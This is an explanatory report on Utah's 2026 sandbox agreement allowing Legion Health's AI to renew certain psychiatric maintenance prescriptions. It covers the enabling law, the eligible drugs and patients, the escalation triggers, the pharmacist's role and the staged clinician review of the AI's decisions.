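# How Utah authorized and monitors Legion Health's AI prescription refills

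## What did Utah approve, and has the service started?

In March 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, that permits an AI system to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions for patients who already take the drugs. State and federal law do not normally let an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press in KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the agreement is a temporary exception lasting 12 months. Utah had made one earlier exception, for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews drugs for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), published in January, presented that program as the first in the country. Doctronic's service is running, but Legion's had not opened to patients by early December 2026.

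### Renewals, refills and first prescriptions

A prescription limits how much of a drug a pharmacy may dispense before somebody has to authorize more. Suppose a clinician starts a patient on sertraline, a common antidepressant, and orders 30 daily tablets with five refills. Each month the patient returns to the pharmacy for another 30 tablets, which the clinician has already authorized. That is a refill in the strict sense, and nobody makes a new medical decision. After the sixth bottle, the pharmacist needs a new authorization, called a renewal, even if the patient feels well and wants the same tablets.

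Utah has agreed to let Legion's AI decide whether to renew a patient's existing prescription unchanged. This is a narrower judgment than writing a first prescription, which requires the prescriber to diagnose the patient, choose a drug and set a dose. Renewal leaves those decisions in place, but it is still a medical judgment because the patient may have developed a side effect, become pregnant or stopped needing the drug since the last prescription. A licensed physician must still write any new prescription and make any change to the dose or how often the patient takes the drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

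Officials and reporters use "refill" and "renewal" loosely. The Utah Department of Commerce used "renewals" on its first web page about the agreement and uses "refills" to mean the same thing on its current one, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. "Renewal" is the accurate word, because a patient with refills left at the pharmacy doesn't need Legion's AI.

A physician or another clinician who can prescribe normally authorizes a renewal, often the one who wrote the original prescription or a colleague covering for them. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent lab results, vital signs or changes in the patient's condition, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The department conceded that precise national data on the depth of review are limited. Legion's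 founders wrote in a post on Y Combinator's *Legion Health* page that a stable patient can wait days or weeks, pay for a visit and chase the pharmacy to get more of a drug that already works. But Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told The Verge that established patients often need no appointment and that most psychiatrists are probably happy to renew for free. Neither account establishes how long a typical Utah patient waits, because Legion sells a service meant to reduce the delay and Kious was speaking from experience rather than from a survey.

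Legion's AI may renew only a short list of psychiatric maintenance drugs, and only for stable patients. Patients continue taking these drugs after their symptoms are under control, to keep the symptoms from returning. The state's example is SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), antidepressants such as sertraline (Zoloft) and fluoxetine (Prozac) that clinicians prescribe for depression and anxiety. People may take them for years at an unchanged dose, so the same prescription needs repeated renewal. The list excludes all controlled substances, which are drugs the law restricts because people can abuse them or become dependent on them.

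### The company and the two state agencies

Former Princeton roommates Yash Patel, Arthur MacWaters and Daniel Wilson founded Legion Health in 2021. Patel, the chief executive, had worked on Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office. MacWaters had been at the consultancy McKinsey, and Wilson had been a product manager for Excel at Microsoft. The company is based in San Francisco and went through Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. Y Combinator lists its team size as 11.

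Legion began as a marketplace that connected patients in Texas with psychiatrists and took insurance from the start, according to YesPress' *Yash Patel*, a profile of the chief executive. In 2024 it relaunched as what it calls an AI-native clinic, where human clinicians treat the patients and software handles scheduling, records, insurance and dealings with pharmacies. The founders say they have automated 95% of the administrative work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the clinic had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas by December 2026. Legion therefore has real experience running a psychiatric practice online, but this is little evidence of how well an AI decides on renewals, because by the founders' own account their AI had until then done the clinic's office work and had not carried out clinical tasks by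 itself.

The founders describe a three-phase plan that starts with the AI-native clinic and ends with "fully autonomous care" in well-defined areas of medicine. They place the Utah renewals in the middle phase, where AI handles routine cases and clinicians supervise the exceptions. They also acknowledge a commercial motive, writing that such authorization lets them cut clinical labor costs as well as administrative ones and shift the industry's economics "from humans to tokens" (tokens are the units of text AI companies usually charge by).

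Legion had raised fairly little money before Utah signed. YesPress lists $2 million in 2022 and $6.3 million in 2024, while DistilINFO's *AI Now Prescribes Mental Health Drugs in Utah* (2026) gave a total of $7 million at the start of April. These figures differ slightly, but the $17 million that Legion announced on 2 December was more than twice either total. The venture firm Nava Ventures led that round, which brought total funding past $23 million by the company's count. Legion plans to use the money to expand to more states.

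Two agencies act for Utah. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, usually called the Office of AI Policy, is a small body within the state's Department of Commerce. The Legislature created it in May 2024 to study how people in Utah use AI, recommend changes in the law, and negotiate agreements that temporarily relax a particular state rule for one company's product. Officials make these agreements under a program formally called the AI Learning Laboratory and more often known as the sandbox. The agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. For medicine, that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines the state's health professionals.

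Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules while it collects evidence. The Department of Commerce has stated that entering into such an agreement does not endorse or approve a company's technology, so the word "approved", used in most headlines, can mislead. According to the department, Utah chose psychiatry because most of its counties have too few mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care.

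### From signature to a planned launch

The parties signed the agreement in mid-March 2026. The public learned of it about two weeks later, though sources differ by a few days on the date. Legion's founders link their announcement to a New York Post article of 27 March, while TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), dated 8 April, says the agreement was posted the week before. Wide attention came on 3 April, when The Verge published Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry of the same date, *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026).

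Many readers that week came away believing that the service was already running. Hart's headline suggested it was, but the article accurately said that the program would start sometime in April and that Legion was only taking names at that point. Gizmodo's *Utah Is Giving Dr. AI the Power to Renew Drug Prescriptions* also said the pilot would open "this month". But a Yahoo Finance item of 2 April, which the jobs site Simplify reproduces on its page about Legion, said the company was already launching its tool, and wrongly placed the company in Utah instead of San Francisco. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026) reported on 3 April that the service "began rolling out this month".

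Legion's wording probably contributed to the mistake. In their spring post on the Y Combinator site, the founders put the Utah program under the heading "What we launched" and wrote that Legion "is rolling out" the renewals. They also called the authorization the first time their AI could carry out a clinical task "in production", a software term for live use with real customers. But the post ends by inviting readers to join a waiting list, and Legion launched only the announcement and a sign-up page that spring.

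The April start did not happen. When Legion announced its new funding on 2 December, it said it planned to launch the Utah pilot by the end of the year. This is the best evidence that the service had not started, because it comes from the company, which had every reason to mention a working service if it had one. Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, described the Utah terms in some detail two days later but reported no start date or Utah patients. No report of a launch had appeared by 5 December. Legion has not publicly explained the delay of about eight months.

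In the spring, Legion had a waiting list for its service and advertised a price of $19 a month, according to Hart and Gizmodo. Other outlets rounded this to $20, so the yearly price would be $228 to $240. Doctronic charges $4 per refill, or $48 a year for a patient who refills one drug every month. The two companies' drug lists differ, and Legion may still change its price, which it advertised long before opening.

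### What "without a doctor" means

A clinician must already have prescribed any psychiatric drug that Legion Health's AI refills. For the first 250 requests, a clinician must also check each case before anything goes to the pharmacy. If the AI's decisions match the clinicians' closely enough, clinicians check the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has gone out, and from then on they review a monthly sample. Hart's article opened by saying that Utah was allowing an AI system to prescribe psychiatric drugs "without a doctor", and Gizmodo used the same phrase, but it fits only part of this arrangement. Hart mentioned later in the article that physicians would closely review the first 1,250 requests, a figure that combines the 250 checked before the prescription goes out with the 1,000 checked afterwards.

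So the phrase describes the period from the 251st request onward, when the AI could approve a renewal and send it to a pharmacy before any Legion clinician had seen it. A pharmacist would still handle the order and could refer it back to a Legion clinician, and a licensed physician's name would still be on the prescription.

Legion may have little time to reach that point in its first term. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's 12 months run from the day the parties signed. If Legion's do too, its first term ends in mid-March 2027, and a launch in the last days of December would leave about 11 weeks. The company would then need about 23 requests a week to complete the stage in which a clinician checks every case first, and nearly 115 a week to get through the following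 1,000 as well. Legion can ask for an extension, and the state may grant up to two of 12 months each. Without an extension or a quick stream of patients, a clinician could approve most or all of the first term's renewals before they reach a pharmacy.

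## How can a state let software renew a prescription?

Utah ordinarily allows only licensed clinicians to authorize prescription renewals, and software cannot hold a license. A company whose AI approved renewals by itself would be practicing a health profession unlawfully, and a doctor who let the company use their name could face discipline. Utah has kept those rules, but in the agreement with Legion Health, the agency that enforces them promises not to act against one use of the company's AI as long as Legion meets agreed conditions. A law passed by the Legislature in 2024 lets the state make that promise.

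### The 2024 law

Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored S.B. 149, which became the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). The act took effect on 1 May 2024 and forms chapter 72 of title 13 of the Utah Code. It created the Office of AI Policy and the sandbox.

The chapter contains nothing specific to medicine, and a company in any regulated field can apply. When the Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic program in January 2026, it already had ElizaChat and Dentacor as partners. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October there were also pilots with Nolla Health and August AI. Nolla's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes well beyond renewing an existing prescription. So Legion's own agreement limits it to unchanged renewals, and the law would allow the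 state to agree to more.

The current law defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as one that permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The Utah Legislature added those words through H.B. 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May, about seven weeks after Legion signed its agreement. The 2024 definition described milder relief, such as smaller fines or time to fix a violation before any penalty, and also allowed "other terms" suited to the technology.

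Doctronic and Legion both signed under the older wording. Doctronic's contract cites a clause of the 2024 law under which a company must obey every requirement that its agreement does not expressly waive or modify, which implies that an agreement could already set some rules aside. But the power to permit something a statute forbids was less explicit in March than it has been since May.

### From application to contract

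The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps. A company begins with an informal conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages describing its product and the regulatory relief it wants. If officials like the proposal, the company writes a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the clinical task, the technology and its plan for managing risk. The office reviews the longer proposal, then sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.

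Next, the company demonstrates the product or gives officials a test version that they can try to make fail. It also hands over its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance policy. The two sides negotiate the contract only after these steps.

To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, a plan to monitor the risks, and limits on the test's size and length. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This standard is modest because the state signs these agreements partly to find out whether the benefits exist. Doctronic argued in its proposal that routine refills carry lower risk and so deserve lighter regulation. It added that all but five of Utah's counties were short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

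Legion may have had a lighter review than a company applying now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since said that a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comments on each clinical proposal and that evaluators from outside the state government will vet new ones. In April 2026, however, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it was not consulted before the Doctronic agreement went ahead.

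The heads of both signing agencies replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed Doctronic's pilot and that it included many of the reviewers' suggestions. They also looked forward to involving the board more. Legion had signed its agreement about five weeks earlier, so the working group and the new evaluators probably had no part in it.

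A medical agreement needs a second signature, from Mark Steinagel, director of the Division of Professional Licensing. The Medical Licensing Board cannot block an agreement because it only advises the division and the department.

A required signature does not show how much the division shaped the terms. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University and an outsider to the project, said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the division knew of the refill project but did not seem to have been much involved in structuring it. But Steinagel co-signed the April letter defending the Doctronic pilot.

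The parties to Legion's agreement are the two state agencies, Legion Health, Inc., and Legion Health PA, according to the title Drug Topics gives for it. Legion Health PA is presumably the medical practice, since "PA" often stands for professional association, a legal form doctors use for their practices.

An agreement of this kind has a main body and at least two attachments. The main body covers duration, reporting and the company's general obligations. Schedule A lists the rules that the state sets aside. Schedule B is the company's proposal, including its safety procedures, which the contract makes binding. Doctronic, for example, needs written approval from the office's director, who must consult the division, to depart from its procedures. Doctronic's agreement also has a Schedule C, which contains its formulary, the list of drugs its AI may renew.

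### The rules Utah set aside

Utah wrote its rules on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth on the assumption that a human prescribes, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin points out in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. For Legion, the state has waived certain enforcement actions by the Division of Professional Licensing over the use of AI "to authorize telehealth renewals", according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

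Schedule A of Doctronic's contract, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes, shows rule by rule how such a waiver can work. Legion has its own Schedule A, and its terms may differ. Doctronic's document is still headed "draft agreement", although all the parties signed it in October 2025.

Under that schedule, Doctronic may use its AI to authorize renewals of Utah residents' verified prescriptions. The division then makes three promises about enforcement.

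The Utah Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic under the section of the Utah Code that prohibits practicing a profession without a license. It also sets aside a related provision in its own regulations, the *General Rule of the Division of Professional Licensing*. The promise applies only to the renewals described in the contract, and only while Doctronic follows it. The AI does not receive a license, and another company that copied the service without an agreement would still be breaking the law.

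Utah has a separate telehealth statute for clinicians who treat patients remotely. Doctronic's AI has the same duties as a human telehealth provider, with some exceptions. The state treats the AI as complying with several of these duties if it follows procedures in the company's proposal.

| Duty of a telehealth clinician | What applies to Doctronic's AI |
|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient and show a license and credentials | Follow the patient workflow in the proposal |
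| Take a history, establish a diagnosis and check for reasons not to prescribe | Follow the patient workflow in the proposal |
| Not prescribe solely on a medical history that the patient supplies | Follow the patient workflow in the proposal |
| Be able to refer the patient elsewhere when medically necessary | Follow the proposal's rules for handing cases to a human |
| Keep medical records and make them available to the patient | No duty under this statute |
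| Be available for related care afterwards | The ordinary duty |

The exception about patient-supplied histories matters because an AI that renews prescriptions online relies heavily on what patients report, and the Utah Legislature's telehealth statute, read strictly, might barely allow that. The state has therefore replaced a general rule with a procedure written for one product, so how well patients are protected depends on the quality of that procedure.

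Normally, a doctor whose name appeared on prescriptions they had never examined could be charged with unprofessional conduct. The division promises not to discipline a clinician working for Doctronic if the clinician's only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber and they had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

Under this wording, a doctor who reviews a request before approving it is still held to the usual standards, because that doctor has done more than supply a name. The protection therefore matters mainly in the later stages of a pilot, when the AI can send a prescription to the pharmacy before any clinician reviews it.

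The schedule lists conduct rules for several professions, including nurses, physicians and physician assistants. Two of the citations, including one for physicians, give title 59, Utah's tax code, instead of title 58, which covers the professions. The citations link to the right sections, so the mistake is probably harmless.

The promise to named prescribers is hard to reconcile with the public FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to the FAQ, every clinical agreement names professionals who are responsible for the tool, and "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". Those standards remain in law, but in Doctronic's case the division has agreed not to enforce many of them against the doctor whose name is on the prescription. The summary of Legion's agreement mentions no equivalent protection for its doctors, though the agreement's Schedule A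 may contain one.

Everything outside the schedule still applies. Doctronic's $39 video visits with physicians, for example, get no relief. The contract binds only the Division of Professional Licensing, so it doesn't change patients' right to sue or the powers of other authorities. A state also cannot waive federal requirements, though a summary of the Associated Press report on KUER's site could give the impression that Utah had done so.

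### Permission without endorsement

The state's disclaimer of endorsement comes from the statute, and Doctronic's contract repeats it. The contract also bars the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising, media or promotional material without the Office of AI Policy's written approval.

Officials have used the word "approval" more loosely. On its page about Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce describes a 12-month pilot "with special approval". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the earlier pilot, opens by stating that the office "has approved a new pilot program", and later states that Utah does not endorse any particular product. These statements are compatible if officials mean that they approved a test of the product, which they have not certified as working.

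But Steinagel and Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of AI Policy, told the Medical Licensing Board that their job is to judge whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". A patient can fairly conclude from the signatures that officials examined Legion's plan and thought it fit to try, but not that the AI decides renewals as well as a psychiatrist would. Utah is running the pilot to find out whether it does.

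### How long the exception lasts

The law caps a first agreement at 12 months. Doctronic's year began on 24 October 2025, when the last party signed. The state announced the program on 6 January 2026, more than ten weeks into the term.

Legion has lost far more time to its delay if its term also runs from signature and so ends in mid-March 2027. But the state lets the parties choose a later effective date, which would also move the end date. The state's summary of the Legion agreement gives the length of the term but not its starting date.

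Legion must request any extension at least 30 days before the term ends, or by about mid-February. Around the same time, the office expects a report on the pilot's first 11 months that describes its safety and measured benefits, such as better access or fewer missed doses, and justifies any extension. If the service opened in the last days of December, Legion would have roughly six weeks of experience with Utah patients to report. The office would then have to decide on an extension before the term expired.

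The 2024 law allowed one 12-month extension, and Doctronic's contract has the same limit. H.B. 320 raised the number of extensions to two. Legion signed its contract before the bill took effect, and if that contract follows Doctronic's, it allows only one.

The newer rule probably still governs. Under the amended law, the office may grant up to two extensions for "any" regulatory mitigation agreement, and the Utah Legislature made no exception for agreements already in force. The office's FAQ on the refill pilots, which covers Legion by name, also gives the limit as two. A one-extension clause in the contract would not be much of an obstacle, since the parties can amend it in writing, and the state has already changed Doctronic's terms. A term that began in mid-March 2026 could last until mid-March 2029 with two full extensions, or until mid-March 2028 with one.

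The state decides whether to extend an agreement and may also end one early. When the relief ends, the ordinary rules apply again, and renewals like those the AI authorized the day before would be unlicensed practice. To make the service permanent, the Legislature would have to change the statutes, and the division would have to revise its regulations. Drug Topics quotes Nau as expecting Utah to need rules for licensing AI prescribers, a category that does not exist in state law today.

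The Office of AI Policy reports to a legislative committee before 30 November each year and can recommend new laws in that report. The 2026 deadline passed before Legion opened its service. Utah's lawmakers next meet for 45 days from January, and their bills usually take effect in May, as H.B. 320 did. Unless they set an earlier date, a law passed in that session would take effect after Legion's term ends in March, and Legion would need an extension to keep renewing prescriptions in the meantime.

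## Which patients and drugs qualify, and what happens to a request?

Legion Health's AI may renew a prescription only when the drug is on an agreed list, the patient is stable and the patient's answers raise no concern. It must send every other request to a clinician. Two news reports based on the agreement, by Hart and TechRepublic, describe these limits in more detail than the state's web pages.

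### The drugs on the list

The formulary consists of antidepressants and drugs for anxiety. TechRepublic named the following:

| Class | Drugs | What they mainly treat |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs | Fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft), escitalopram (Lexapro), citalopram (Celexa), paroxetine (Paxil) | Depression and anxiety disorders |
| SNRIs, which act on noradrenaline as well as serotonin | Venlafaxine XR (Effexor XR), desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), duloxetine (Cymbalta) | Depression and anxiety; duloxetine also treats nerve pain |
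| Other antidepressants | Bupropion SR and XL (Wellbutrin), mirtazapine, trazodone | Depression; doctors also often prescribe trazodone for sleep |
| Non-sedative anxiety drug | Buspirone | Long-lasting anxiety |
| Antihistamine | Hydroxyzine | Anxiety, and also itching |

That makes 13 drugs, or 14 if you count separately the two forms of bupropion, which release the drug at different speeds. Hart said the agreement covers 15. TechRepublic introduced its list with "including", so it may have left out one or two, and 15 is the best figure available.

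The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its FAQ that the lists for its refill pilots range from roughly 20 drugs to roughly 200, with Doctronic's the longest. The lower figure may be a loose rounding of Legion's 15, or Legion's list may have grown since the spring. The state revises these lists and has removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's.

In December, Pennic gave a shorter list, writing that the pilot covers "specifically" fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, venlafaxine XR and duloxetine. All five are on TechRepublic's list, so Legion may plan to open with fewer drugs than Utah allows. Until the company publishes its launch list, patients who take bupropion or mirtazapine can't be sure the service will cover them.

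### The drugs Utah excluded

The state's public pages list the main exclusions without giving medical reasons, but psychiatrists would recognize the reasons easily.

Legion's AI is not allowed to renew controlled substances in Utah. Some patients misuse or sell these drugs, so a prescriber has to watch for signs such as early requests and lost bottles. The exclusion covers stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, such as Adderall, which Legion offers, according to Gizmodo.

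Benzodiazepines, such as alprazolam (Xanax), calm anxiety quickly, but the body adapts to them, so a patient who stops suddenly can have seizures. Taking them with opioids or alcohol can stop a patient's breathing. Hypnotics, or sleeping pills, pose some of the same dangers. Most of these drugs are controlled substances, which are already excluded, so naming them mainly makes it clear that they don't qualify.

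Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They can cause weight gain, diabetes and lasting involuntary movements, so prescribers need to examine patients and order blood tests. Patients who relapse may not realize they are ill, so a questionnaire is a poor way to detect a relapse. Clozapine, an antipsychotic used when other drugs have not helped, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so doctors order regular blood counts.

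Lithium and valproate steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder. An effective dose of lithium is close to a toxic one, and dehydration or common painkillers such as ibuprofen can raise the amount in the blood too much. Patients taking lithium need regular tests of their lithium level, kidneys and thyroid. Valproate can damage the liver and cause serious birth defects.

Utah also excluded any drug that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) before a safe renewal. This exclusion could affect some patients whose drug is on the list. For example, citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses, and a doctor may want an ECG for a patient who also has heart disease. To recognize such a case, the AI would need information about the heart disease from the patient or from medical records.

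Blood pressure is a similar problem, because venlafaxine can raise it. David Nau, the pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but Doctronic's AI cannot. Legion's AI would have the same limitation with a patient on venlafaxine.

### Which patients qualify

The service is for Utah residents who are in the state when they use it, according to TechRepublic. States regulate medical care based on where the patient is, so a Utah resident on a trip to Nevada would have to return to Utah to use it.

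Patients must also be stable. Hart reported that this excludes anyone who has recently changed drug or dose, or who has been in a psychiatric hospital in the last year. Antidepressants usually take several weeks to work, and side effects often appear during that time, so a patient who has just changed dose needs a follow-up more than a renewal. The public accounts don't define "recent", so it could mean two weeks or six months.

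Someone must already have prescribed the drug, but sources differ on who. Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026) reported that it had to be a psychiatrist. Hart wrote "a clinician", and the state's FAQ uses both "a licensed clinician" and "a licensed physician". The difference matters because family doctors and nurse practitioners write many antidepressant prescriptions. Health Tech World based its report on Hart's article, so "psychiatrist" is probably a mistake.

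Hart reported that patients using AI renewals must check in with a health care provider every 10 refills or after six months, whichever comes first. The FAQ describes the check-in as a visit, in person or by telehealth, with a clinician licensed in Utah. A patient who collects a 30-day supply each month would reach the six-month limit first, after about six refills. The 10-refill limit would come first only if each supply lasted less than about 18 days.

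### From request to pharmacy

Maria, a hypothetical patient in the small Utah city of Price, has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for depression for two years. Her pharmacist tells her she has no refills left, so she asks Legion for a renewal. Nau pointed out that many patients learn only at the pharmacy that their refills have run out, and that the pharmacy may then contact the usual prescriber itself. With Legion, as with Doctronic, the patient has to start the request.

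Legion first has to tell Maria that she is dealing with generative AI, and she must explicitly opt in. Utah law already requires businesses to disclose AI in some circumstances. The 2024 act that created the sandbox covers people who deal with AI in a regulated occupation, and a 2025 law, S.B. 226, extended the duty to consumer transactions.

Next, Maria proves her identity with a government ID and a selfie, according to Pennic. Software in such systems compares the selfie with the ID photo, which makes it harder to get drugs in someone else's name.

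Maria must then show that she has a prescription, for example by photographing the label on her pill bottle. The label lists the drug, the dose and usually the prescriber. It shows what a pharmacy once dispensed, but not whether she still takes the tablets or whether a doctor has since told her to stop. In their post on Y Combinator's site, Legion's founders describe a safety review "grounded in medication and chart context", which suggests that the AI can also consult medical records. It isn't clear what records Legion would have for Maria, who has never been its patient.

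The AI then asks about her symptoms, any side effects and how well the drug is working. It also asks about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that the "workflow does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment". He meant that the limits on drugs and patients, the AI's safety screens, the pharmacist and the option of involving a clinician all add protection.

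Maria reports that her mood is steady, she has no side effects and she isn't pregnant. Her dose hasn't changed, and nothing in her answers requires a clinician, so the AI can approve the same drug at the same dose. It may not switch her to another antidepressant, even by cross-tapering (lowering the dose of one drug while gradually introducing another).

The renewal then goes to the patient's pharmacy. For the first 250 requests, a clinician checks the renewal before it goes out. Each renewal lists the name, license number and national identification number of a physician, who is the prescriber of record.

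Legion's monthly reports to the state must count denied renewals as well as accepted ones, so some requests will be refused. The public descriptions mention only two outcomes, a renewal or a referral to a clinician, so it is unclear whether the AI can refuse a request by itself.

### When the AI must hand over to a clinician

TechRepublic and Pennic between them give these triggers for escalation:

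| Trigger | Why a clinician is needed |
|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The patient may need urgent help, and a new supply of tablets could be used in an overdose |
| Signs of mania or its milder form, hypomania | An antidepressant can start or worsen an episode |
| A change related to pregnancy | Somebody must weigh the drug's risks to the baby against the risk of relapse |
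| Severe side effects | The patient may need to stop the drug or have treatment |
| Worsening symptoms, or a drug that no longer works | The patient may need a new dose or drug, which the AI may not prescribe |
| An identity or prescription that does not match | The request may involve the wrong person, drug or dose |
| A request from the patient or the pharmacist | Either may have noticed something the AI missed |

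Legion's founders say that any ambiguous, higher-risk or out-of-scope case goes to a clinician. The Office of AI Policy similarly requires the AI in all its refill pilots to refer a case when the AI receives conflicting information or when the patient may have a problem with the medication. A patient may ask for a human at any point without giving a reason.

A second invented patient, Tom, takes 10 mg of escitalopram for depression. His ID, selfie and bottle label all match, his dose has not changed for a year, and he has never been in a psychiatric hospital. But he tells the AI that he feels better than he has in years, sleeps three hours a night without getting tired, and has just spent his savings on a business he thought of last week.

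Those answers suggest mania, so the AI must stop. It may not diagnose Tom or change his treatment. A Utah-licensed clinician would have to determine whether he is manic, whether he should stop the escitalopram and whether he needs a drug such as lithium.

People in a manic episode often feel excellent, so Tom could truthfully answer that his drug works well and causes no side effects. The AI would have to ask about his sleep, energy or spending to detect the mania.

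The state's web page on the pilot describes escalation as immediate and patients who need a clinician as "quickly connected" to one. TechRepublic reported that the agreement sets a looser deadline, under which urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day counts as eight hours, a case the AI flags at 5 p.m. on a Friday could reach the queue as late as 5 p.m. the following Wednesday. If "24 business hours" means one working day, the deadline would be Monday afternoon. Either way, the deadline is for reaching the queue, and the clinician's answer could take longer.

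This is far too slow for someone who is suicidal. The state's pages do not describe what the AI would tell such a patient in the meantime, such as how to reach a crisis line. In its FAQ, the Office of AI Policy gives patients "in any active pilot" the right to request a free physician consultation at any hour. But that sentence is in a section about pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, so it may not apply to Legion.

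Delay can also harm a patient who is not in crisis. People who suddenly stop paroxetine or venlafaxine may feel dizzy and sick within days. A patient who waits until the bottle is empty to request a refill could miss doses if the request triggers a clinician's review.

The office tells companies to treat an escalation as the AI working correctly, and says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". But Legion appears to have a financial incentive to escalate less, because it advertises a flat monthly fee and a request costs it more when a clinician has to handle it. The FAQ does not explain how the agreements remove that incentive.

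### What the pharmacist can do

The Office of AI Policy says it designed the refill pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. A pharmacist who receives Maria's renewal can fill it or send it back to a licensed physician at Legion. Legion must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. It must also be able to give them her original prescriber's details, which it obtains when it verifies her prescription.

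In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a commentary on Utah's first pilot, the law firm Quarles asked whether pharmacies could readily tell that AI was involved. Drug Topics reported that companies must clearly identify AI-generated renewals to the pharmacist. Quarles also asked how a pharmacist's own duty to check that a prescription is valid applies when AI made the decision, a question the state's FAQ does not answer.

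The pharmacist may know about medications that the AI does not. Nau said pharmacists know all the medications a patient is receiving. Suppose another doctor had prescribed Maria tramadol, an opioid painkiller, and she forgot to mention it. Tramadol and sertraline together can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin, and a pharmacist who had dispensed both could catch the combination.

This check has limits, partly because a patient may use more than one pharmacy. Maria's renewal would be marked as AI-generated and carry a Legion physician's name, but the drug and dose would match her previous prescription. The public descriptions don't mention giving the pharmacist her screening answers. If she had understated her symptoms to the AI, the pharmacist would have little reason to question the order unless Maria seemed unwell at the counter.

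### What the public descriptions leave out

Legion's account of the service does not identify the AI model that handles requests. Pennic reported that the company built a platform called Northstar, which combines medical records, scheduling, insurance checks and pharmacy coordination. That name covers the whole system, so it does not identify the language model Legion uses or show whether the company built or licensed it.

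It is also unclear how the model and any fixed rules share the decision. Legion refers to "conservative eligibility gates", which could be simple rules, such as one that sends every patient who reports a pregnancy to a clinician. Such a rule gives the same result every time. If a language model is instead used to assess whether a patient's free-text answer suggests mania, the result may depend on the patient's wording. Outsiders would need to test the two designs differently.

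Legion and the state have described the topics of the screening questions, but their web pages do not give the questions or the answers that trigger escalation. The wording matters because "Have you felt unusually energetic while sleeping very little?" would probably catch Tom, while "Is your mood stable?" might not. Legion's detailed proposal to the state may specify the wording, since these agreements normally attach the proposal as a binding schedule.

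The pages also give no minimum age. Utah's acne pilot with Nolla Health sends anyone under 18 to a clinician or blocks the request. Age also matters for Legion because antidepressants carry a warning about suicidal thoughts in children and young adults.

They also don't mention whether Legion will tell the original prescriber about a renewal. Nau said of Doctronic that a patient's usual doctor would not know the AI had renewed a drug unless the doctor checked. If Legion works the same way, Maria's doctor in Price could see that her last prescription had run out and wrongly conclude that she had stopped taking sertraline.

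## When does a physician check the AI's decisions?

Clinicians check less at each of the three stages of Legion Health's pilot. To advance, the company must show high concordance, meaning that the AI and the human reviewer reached the same decision on nearly every request. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives these thresholds:

| Requests | When a clinician reviews them | Concordance needed to advance |
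|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% |
| Next 1,000 | After the prescription has gone out | Above 99% |
| All later requests | Monthly, in a random sample | None given |

Doctronic's contract names concordance as a benchmark but sets no figure for it, so Legion's terms are firmer in this respect.

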